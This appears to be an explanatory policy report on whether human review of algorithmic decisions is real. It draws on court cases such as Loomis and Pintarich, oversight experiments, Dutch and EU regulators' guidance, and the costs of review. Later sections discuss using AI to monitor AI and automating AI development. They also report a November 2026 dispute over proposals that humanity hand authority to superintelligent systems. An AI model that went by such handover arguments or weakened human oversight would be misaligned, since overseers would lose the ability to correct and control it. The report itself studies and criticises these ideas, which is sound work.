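American courts have justified the use of risk scores by pointing to the judge's discretion. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, upheld the sentence of a man whom a tool called COMPAS had rated as high-risk. The trial judge had cited the COMPAS report and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

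Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score's validity, and because the score took his gender into account. The court rejected both arguments. It held that judges could consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, but that a score could not determine the sentence and had to come with a list of warnings about the tool. The court accepted that the trial judge had relied on independent factors and would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

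Green finds a contradiction in this reasoning. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it can never change one, there is no reason to show it to the judge. The court could answer that a judge may give a factor some weight without letting it decide the case alone. This works in principle, but in a close case even a small weight can decide the outcome. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said that, other things being equal, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely.

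The test is also hard to apply because it relies on the judge's own account. Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and prison, sees a high score and chooses prison. He can honestly list the offender's record and the seriousness of the crime as independent reasons, without realising that the score changed his decision. His discretion doesn't solve the problem of secrecy either, because he presumably cannot examine the company's method.

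Still, Loomis knew about the score, heard the judge's reasons and could appeal. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after glancing at a score often gets none of this.

### The rule against surrendering discretion

English administrative law has long dealt with officials who sign decisions that someone else has made. An official who has discretion under a law must exercise it herself or through someone properly authorised, and may not automatically follow another body's view.

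In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. The same reasoning should apply if a benefits law requires an official to judge each case but her office tells her to refuse everyone to whom software gives a high fraud score.

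The rule allows officials to follow a general policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords accepted a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25, provided the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An office could probably use a score as a starting point if its staff would consider reasons to depart from it. It is difficult to prove that staff would refuse to consider them without a written instruction or a record of how they handled many cases.

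When a challenge succeeds, the consequences fall mainly on the authority, because its decision is set aside and it usually has to make a new one. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since the official's failure to decide counts against the institution. But the official can often reach the same result again after a proper review.

Requiring a human mind behind a decision can also hurt the person the requirement is supposed to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter in a tax official's name. He understood it to mean that he would owe no further interest if he paid a lump sum, which he did. The tax office later demanded the interest. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision and did not bind the office, because no official had gone through the mental process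 of deciding to waive the interest.

Private companies generally have no such duty to exercise discretion, but they may have promised that a person will decide. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth proceed. Patients alleged that an algorithm had effectively made the company's decisions to stop paying for their care after they left hospital, although its policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors made such decisions. The judge allowed the breach of contract claim because the court could resolve it by comparing those documents with what the company did. The patients would not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

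## Ways to make review real, and how regulators test for it

A court can learn from an insurer's records that doctors never properly reviewed its denials, but only after patients have gone without care. An organisation can act earlier by arranging reviewers' work so that they are more likely to notice a wrong output before signing it. Different remedies address different causes of deference, but researchers have tested only some of them, mostly in short experiments.

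### Judging before seeing the output

The most direct way to counter anchoring is to hide the software's output until the reviewer has formed her own view. A loan officer reads the application, records "approve" or "refuse", and only then sees the score. If the two differ, she has to decide which is right. Either way, the bank has a record of her view from before the score could influence it.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who were immediately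 shown a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays of pets with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

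Deciding before seeing the algorithm's output did not take the radiologists any longer, probably because they had to study the X-ray in either case. But a benefits officer who would otherwise glance at a score has to read the whole file, so the software saves her office much less time. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests a less time-consuming version in its draft guidance for consultation, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Staff make only some decisions before seeing the algorithm's output, and the organisation compares the two. A reviewer can get around either version by typing "refuse" on every file and changing it once the score appears.

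The draft also recommends prompts that break up routine, such as control questions. An algorithm could give separate warnings about theft, burglary and vandalism instead of a single risk score, so the reviewer has to think about what each one means. But the regulator warns that presenting cases differently can change the decisions, so the organisation has to check that it still treats people equally.

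### Explanations and the parole experiment

An explanation should help a reviewer who cannot check an output because she doesn't know what it is based on. If the screen shows that an old address lowered the score, she knows to check the address. Trials have mostly been disappointing. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. In one, participants accepted the AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. In the other, only a display of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on trust, and explanations could make joint decisions less accurate. Reviewers may find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with reasons.

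Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, which warned people about the system's bias instead of justifying its advice. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from adapted court data. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the charts and the recommendations, and the recommendations were right half the time.

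The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without help, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

The number of cases may account for the whole improvement. Someone who decides only four cases from each group will often do better on one group by luck. A participant who treated both groups alike and was right 60% of the time, roughly the average in this experiment, would show an average accuracy gap between the groups of about 27 percentage points over four cases per group, 19 over eight and 14 over sixteen. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of cases would not distort the results, but this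 calculation suggests they would.

The experiment provides little evidence that the chart reduced deference. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, although a larger share of participants' decisions to deny parole were right when they had the chart. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 when they saw only the recommendations.

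### Reasons for agreeing, and planted errors

If staff must give a written reason only when they override an output, an office can make agreeing less attractive by asking for a written reason either way. Under the Dutch draft, training should similarly prepare staff to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one.

There is some evidence that accountability helps. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer automation errors on a simulated flight task when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The study did not test forms that require written reasons, which take time to complete. If a bank handles 1,000 applications, its staff override 50 and each reason takes three minutes to write, explaining only the overrides takes two and a half hours, while explaining every decision takes 50 hours. Reviewers under pressure will soon paste "score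 consistent with file" into every form. A form that requires a particular fact, such as the applicant's largest monthly expense, is harder to complete without opening the file.

Planted errors address people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly inserting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this doesn't harm their performance or affect anyone outside. The Dutch regulator calls this "mystery shopping". Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Feedback seems to matter, since Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

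Planted errors also let an office measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which it can't do from an ordinary log. If she catches 40 out of 50, her rate is 80%, with a margin of error from roughly 67% to 89%. But that rate applies only to the kinds of errors the office planted. People in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most apparent typing mistakes but missed most errors that required knowledge of accounting rules. An office could therefore report an excellent rate by planting only errors that are easy to spot, such as misplaced decimal points. It also has to make sure that no real applicant gets a refusal letter because a reviewer missed a planted error.

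### More reviewers, fewer cases or a sample

A second reviewer may catch what the first overlooks. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review independently, a record of how often they disagree, and a procedure for resolving disagreements. Independence is essential. In another flight experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions from the computer. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. An office can hide each reviewer's verdict from the other, but it then pays for two complete reviews.

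Caseload limits deal with time pressure. The EDPS checklist includes rest periods after demanding decisions and recommends that operators do no other work while they oversee a system. The Dutch regulator declines to name a minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision. The evidence for limits is mostly indirect. For example, the pathologists relied more on AI under a countdown. Limits would also require more staff. At ten minutes each, the 300 cases that one reviewer now handles in a day would take 50 hours, so the office would need almost seven reviewers.

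It could instead keep one reviewer and give her a random sample of 45 cases a day. Suppose six of the 300 daily outputs are wrong, a quick check catches 20% of errors, and a thorough one catches 90%. Checking everything quickly would correct an average of 1.2 errors a day, and checking the sample thoroughly would correct about 0.8. The sample helps fewer people directly, but a reviewer with ten minutes per case may discover why the software made a mistake, and fixing the cause could prevent it in other cases.

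But nobody reviews the other 255 cases, and if those decisions are significant, they fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Sampling therefore works better as a check on the system than as a substitute for prior review. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example and calls for a sample with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The Dutch draft adds a useful variation for software that selects people for investigation, which is to mix in some people at random so that staff can no longer assume every file is suspicious.

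### Designing work that people can keep doing

Even a reviewer with enough time may lose interest. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had marked tests in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless.

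The participants then preferred to focus on some of the answers, such as borderline cases or those with zero or full marks. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students, while another who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed found the work more satisfying. Reviewers who enjoy correcting only harsh marks could bias the review by leaving generous ones alone.

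When the participants designed their own screens, they added filters and information about the AI's confidence. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. Leaving it out would discourage people from marking everything again, but it would leave no record of which answers anyone had looked at.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations with students every week. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything.

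In the final weeks, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface with filters, a page for sharing interesting conversations, and feedback on their comments. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time in the study that the comments changed the system. The filters made the work more stimulating, and the shared page gave tutors a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot remove that doubt if reviewers never see the effect of their work. Loan clerks have the same problem if they never hear what happened to applicants.

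Neither study measured how many errors people caught, so they show what makes oversight bearable rather than what makes it accurate.

### Justifying the tool and distrusting the overseer

All these remedies rest on the assumption that the organisation should use the software. Under Ben Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

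In the earlier example of a benefits office, officials made fewer mistakes alone than when they reviewed the software's decisions. Such a pilot test, comparing the two, would have shown the legislature that requiring review did not make the software acceptable. Similarly, under the EDPS checklist, an organisation should not put into use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

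The weakness is that agencies would probably run their own pilots. An agency that wants the software could choose its best staff, give them 30 cases a day and report excellent results, then assign 300 a day once it has approval. The approval would therefore have to cover working conditions as well as the tool, and lapse if those conditions change.

Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust" of the people who oversee AI. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions so that they don't have to rely on officials being wise and honest. Laux derives six principles for AI overseers from this tradition, including a duty to justify decisions, limited mandates, collective decisions and transparency. In a benefits office, this could mean rotating reviewers between teams, having a panel decide the hardest cases and publishing audit results.

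Laux's later work with Kevin Baum, which Faas and colleagues use in their study of the tutors, helps explain why someone should check the reviewers too. If software cannot issue a decision until a clerk approves it, the clerk is part of the process that produces the decision. If she routinely approves everything, there is no oversight, and only someone outside the process can notice. But an auditor can also sign a report without reading the files, so another layer of review helps only if the people doing it have the time and incentive to find fault.

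### What European regulators look for

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator's announcement, says the guidance gives organisations examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March draft develops the same four themes and says it is not a checklist, because the right answers depend on the decision.

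The questions about people concern what a human can add. For example, an algorithm may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a manager can see that he had a dentist's appointment. If the manager cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. Where the decision and the algorithm both require specialist knowledge, the regulator suggests using a team.

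Under technology and design, organisations should consider how the screen influences the reviewer. A red risk score can make her suspect fraud before she has read anything, and a score of 0.5 without explanation gives her very little information. The process questions cover timing, workload and authority. In one example, a manager sees that a warning about poor performance is about the wrong employee, but nobody has told her how to correct the system.

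Governance covers training, testing and responsibility. Organisations should test the algorithm with its human reviewers before using it, to find out how long a review takes and what information is missing. Once it is in use, they should track overrides, complaints and requests for human intervention. The regulator treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation.

The Dutch tax administration shows how far practice can be from this. In August 2025 the regulator reviewed the administration's answers about more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) ("Explanation of the request to make a plan"), it noted that the administration had reported human involvement for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. Fewer than 10% of the tools had been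 through a data protection impact assessment, where organisations are supposed to record what the human does.

The regulator did not accept the reported involvement as meaningful. It told the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, to investigate and asked for a plan by December 2025. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarised one of the regulator's concerns as being that meaningful human involvement was sometimes missing, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. An organisation has to be able to show that it complies, so the difference between the two matters less to a regulator than it seems.

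The EDPS set a more demanding standard in its 2025 paper on human oversight. It calls oversight meaningful if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, whereas the test under Article 22 is only whether a person had real influence. It also proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and add effective oversight. This resembles Colorado's presumption but has no legal force. The EDPS also warns against assuming that software will pass difficult cases to a person. For example, a welfare system has to be designed to recognise when someone's income records conflict with what she declared.

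EU data protection authorities also plan a coordinated action on recruitment for 2027, following the 2026 action on transparency. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, the board chooses a priority for each action, national authorities work on it in their own countries, and the board combines the results. If the recruitment action covers automated screening, authorities could compare how employers in different countries review rejections by the same software, which a single complaint rarely allows.

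### Evidence of real review, and how to fake it

A regulator cannot observe what a reviewer is thinking, but can find evidence of it in the organisation's records. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful, though an organisation that knows what the regulator is looking for can manipulate each of them.

| Evidence | Sign of nominal review | How to game it | A harder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers approve files in seconds or without opening them | Leave files open in the background, or make the software wait before it accepts a click | Compare the times with the documents opened and the hours each reviewer worked |
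| Planted errors | Reviewers miss obvious mistakes | Plant easy errors, or warn staff that a test is coming | The regulator chooses the errors and the date |
| Reversals by reviewer | Some reviewers never change an output | Set a quota of reversals, or change trivial details | Have outsiders re-examine a sample of reversals and agreements |
| Authority in practice | Managers undo reversals or penalise the people who make them | Write a policy that lets anyone override | Follow recent reversals to the end, and interview staff without their managers |

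Reversal rates for each reviewer are more informative than a single rate for the office, especially if the office assigns cases at random. Suppose reviewers change 1.5% of outputs on average. A reviewer who changes outputs at that rate has only about a 1% chance of changing none in 300 cases. A regulator should ask a reviewer with no reversals in 300 cases how she works, and after 1,000 cases luck is no longer a plausible explanation. This test identifies reviewers who never disagree with the outputs, but it doesn't show whether their colleagues disagree for good reasons.

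Formal records are weakest as evidence of whether reviewers have the authority to change a decision. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Minutes of the group's meetings could have recorded long expert discussions of the algorithm without revealing this, so a regulator checking the group's authority would have had to ask what happened when the experts objected.

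Collecting this evidence involves monitoring reviewers, which the Dutch regulator warns may make staff less willing to question an algorithm, as the Polish employment counsellors seem to have been. An office that examines only reversals would create the same pressure. It can avoid this by examining agreements just as often, and by using planted errors to identify reviewers who need more time or training before it considers disciplining anyone.

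## Whether human-review rules slow automation

Most ways of getting reviewers to consider decisions properly take more staff time, which could slow the spread of AI. If a person has to consider every loan refusal properly, a bank can automate refusals only as fast as it can hire reviewers. Some researchers expect AI to change society gradually, partly because laws and institutions will keep consequential decisions with people. But requiring human review hardly slows automation if reviewers only sign off on the system's decisions.

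### The normal-technology argument

The best-known argument that AI will bring change gradually is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. A new AI method likewise has little effect until companies build products with it and people change how they work. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say regulation is one of the things that slow this process.

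Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on consequential decisions is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores. Most use simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation such as the EU AI Act often enforces this caution.

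This is good evidence that complex methods reach such fields slowly, but weaker evidence that people still make the decisions. A simple formula can refuse a loan as automatically as a modern AI model can, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that these tools have proliferated. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed little more than a comparison of two sets of income records. Even *AI is not normal technology*, which rejects the comparison with earlier technologies, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

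Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and predict that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. But they argue that requiring a person to approve every decision would, in most settings, remove so much of the benefit of automation that either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. They also criticise laws that classify decisions as either automated or not, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, because a company that adopts one of these methods may face the same duties as a company with no oversight.

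Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases would certainly be cheaper, but it works only if the software flags the cases it gets wrong. A reviewer would probably never see the bank applicant whose file contains a namesake's debts, since nothing would lead the software to flag those debts as doubtful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for self-driving cars, where a crash immediately damages the company's reputation. They acknowledge that markets have worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a product. Wrongly refused loans are more like the social media case, because the bank seldom finds out about them. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim may even save money.

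### What a real review costs

Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. At ten minutes each, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours. The table assumes that a doctor works 300 hours in two months and costs $100 an hour.

| Time per case | Total hours | Doctors needed | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $10,000 | $0.03 |
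| 1 minute | 5,000 | 17 | $500,000 | $1.67 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 167 | $5 million | $16.67 |

Proper review also limits how much software can speed up the whole process. Suppose an official takes 15 minutes to decide a case herself and 10 minutes to review the software's decision properly. The software can then save at most a third of her time, even if it decides instantly. If she signs without reviewing the decision, the software saves nearly all of her time.

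The cost of review does not always make automation unprofitable. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it denied, so a $17 review would have left most of that saving. However, a doctor who read the files would presumably have approved some of the tests. Real review discourages automation mainly where each decision is worth little. If the law requires review only for denials, an insurer might automatically pay any claim worth less than $17. Patients would benefit, but the insurer would be automating more decisions.

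The incentive to cheat is much larger than the cost per case suggests. In this example, nominal review saves $4.99 million. If the company has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be about $100 million to offset that saving. The Dutch regulator fined Uber much more than that, but for decisions in which it found no human involvement.

### Paying for review, faking it or avoiding it

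An organisation facing these costs can staff the review properly, make it nominal, use a legal exception or give up the system.

The Catalan prison service has at least staffed its review, but its validators nearly always agree with the software, so staffing alone does not prove that the review is real. The Mayo Clinic in the United States is a more encouraging example. It uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but according to the British magazine Prospect, it has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. This fits the view that AI can spread without displacing the people who check it, but it is not clear that a mandate caused the hiring, and the clinic may simply have had more scans to read.

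An organisation that can review decisions in name only, without penalty, rarely has a financial reason to abandon its software. Cigna's system is the clearest example of such review. Poland stopped profiling unemployed people after a human rights challenge, not because of the cost of review, which had been low.

Legislators can instead provide an exception, as Germany's did. After the SCHUFA ruling, the agency needed one for scores that lenders rely on heavily. Bergmann (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports that the ruling changed little in Germany at first because of the country's own data protection law. A new section of that law, 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of Germany's data protection authorities, explains that section 37a creates a further exception to the ban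 in Article 22. The section replaces the older provision whose validity the Wiesbaden court had doubted.

A company that uses the exception still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for using the data. The authorities also want companies that rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis to consider the restrictions in section 37a, whether or not a score feeds an automated decision. A bank that has a clerk review the score before refusing an applicant would therefore not avoid the restrictions entirely.

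SCHUFA has also changed the score itself. PwC Legal describes several changes to the method in 2026 and the legal pressure behind them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice added to that pressure in October by sending four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to Dresden for a new hearing, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's dispute with SCHUFA, which had sent him a table of the scores it had given its customers over the previous year. For enquiries from a single bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The Federal Court requires explanations that people can understand. It also made it easier for an applicant to show that a score determined a refusal, because she can rely on the short time between the bank receiving the score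 and turning her down. Like Colorado's presumption, this means she does not have to prove what happened inside the bank, so a clerk's signature protects the bank less.

The commentator Hubrig (2026) argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts") that the rulings still matter even though SCHUFA is already replacing its old model, because they set a dangerous direction for the future.

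There is less evidence about the lenders. PwC Legal advises them to explain how scores influence their decisions and to provide genuine human intervention, but this advice does not show that any bank has hired more reviewers. The documented changes since the ruling are to the law, the score and the explanations applicants can demand.

### What better software does to a reviewer's value

Human review costs more per error caught when the software is more accurate. Suppose a reviewer whose time costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each case and catches 90% of errors. If the software gets 2% of cases wrong, she catches an error about every nine hours. If it gets 0.1% wrong, she catches one about every 185 hours, at a cost of about $18,500. In practice she would probably catch even fewer, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

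The same reviewer can also turn from a help into a hindrance. Suppose she wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions she sees.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Software wrong in 20 | Software wrong in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 18 | 0.9 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 9.8 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The reviewer cuts mistakes by about 40% with the weaker software, but with the better software she leaves ten times as many as it would make alone. Review reduces mistakes only when the software's error rate is above *f* / (*f* + *d*), where *d* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. In this example, the threshold is about 1.1%.

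An organisation could reasonably stop reviewing every case once its software passes that point. But it has to know the software's error rate, and progress in AI will not lower every kind of error. A better model can still be given someone else's debt records, and no model can know for certain who will reoffend. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where a person working with AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They also predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Bail decisions may already be closer to chess than this implies, since most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made them worse by overruling the algorithm.

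### Using AI to check AI

Reviewers can use AI to keep up with the volume of decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of ways to control AI includes language models that check whether another system's proposed actions are safe, and simple, reliable systems that oversee more capable ones. A benefits office could have a second model read all 300,000 files and send a person only the 3% that look wrong. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 9,000 files would take 1,500 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all of them.

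The saving is real, but both systems may make the same mistake. If the first is wrong in 2% of cases and the second independently catches 80% of those errors, 0.4% of decisions remain wrong. If both use the same incorrect record of a claimant's income, the second may miss the error. The official may also start approving whatever the second system recommends, which would recreate the rubber-stamping problem. Colorado's rules avoid this by barring AI from assisting the reviewer when a rejected applicant asks for a review.

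AI companies face the same problem in their own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate most AI development, leaving people to read the results of experiments and review reports. Piper objects that this necessarily means less human oversight. Checking every step by hand, however, would remove much of the reason for automating the work.

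If AI becomes more accurate than the people who check it, the case for a human decision has to rest more on legitimacy. A claimant may want someone to hear her and answer for the result, and voters may want public power to stay with people they can remove from office. These reasons do not depend on the official making fewer mistakes than the machine, but an official who signs without reading the file gives neither the claimant nor the voters what they want.

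### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any person). On this view, once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give up control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

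The report also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

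Other leaders rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

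Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticised what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

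Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern, but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said more automation could save many lives, but some uses may need to slow down or stop, for example to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors too autonomously.

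Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei on this point. Axios stood by its original report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

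Five days later, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warns that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

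The stated positions are closer than the argument suggested. Altman, Amodei and Burnham all want people to remain in control of society, and Burnham's proposal is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's monitoring than to having a person approve every output. None of them has said clearly how human control would apply to an ordinary benefits decision. Under Amodei's distinction, software could assess a claim from beginning to end, but refusing the claim is also an act of government.
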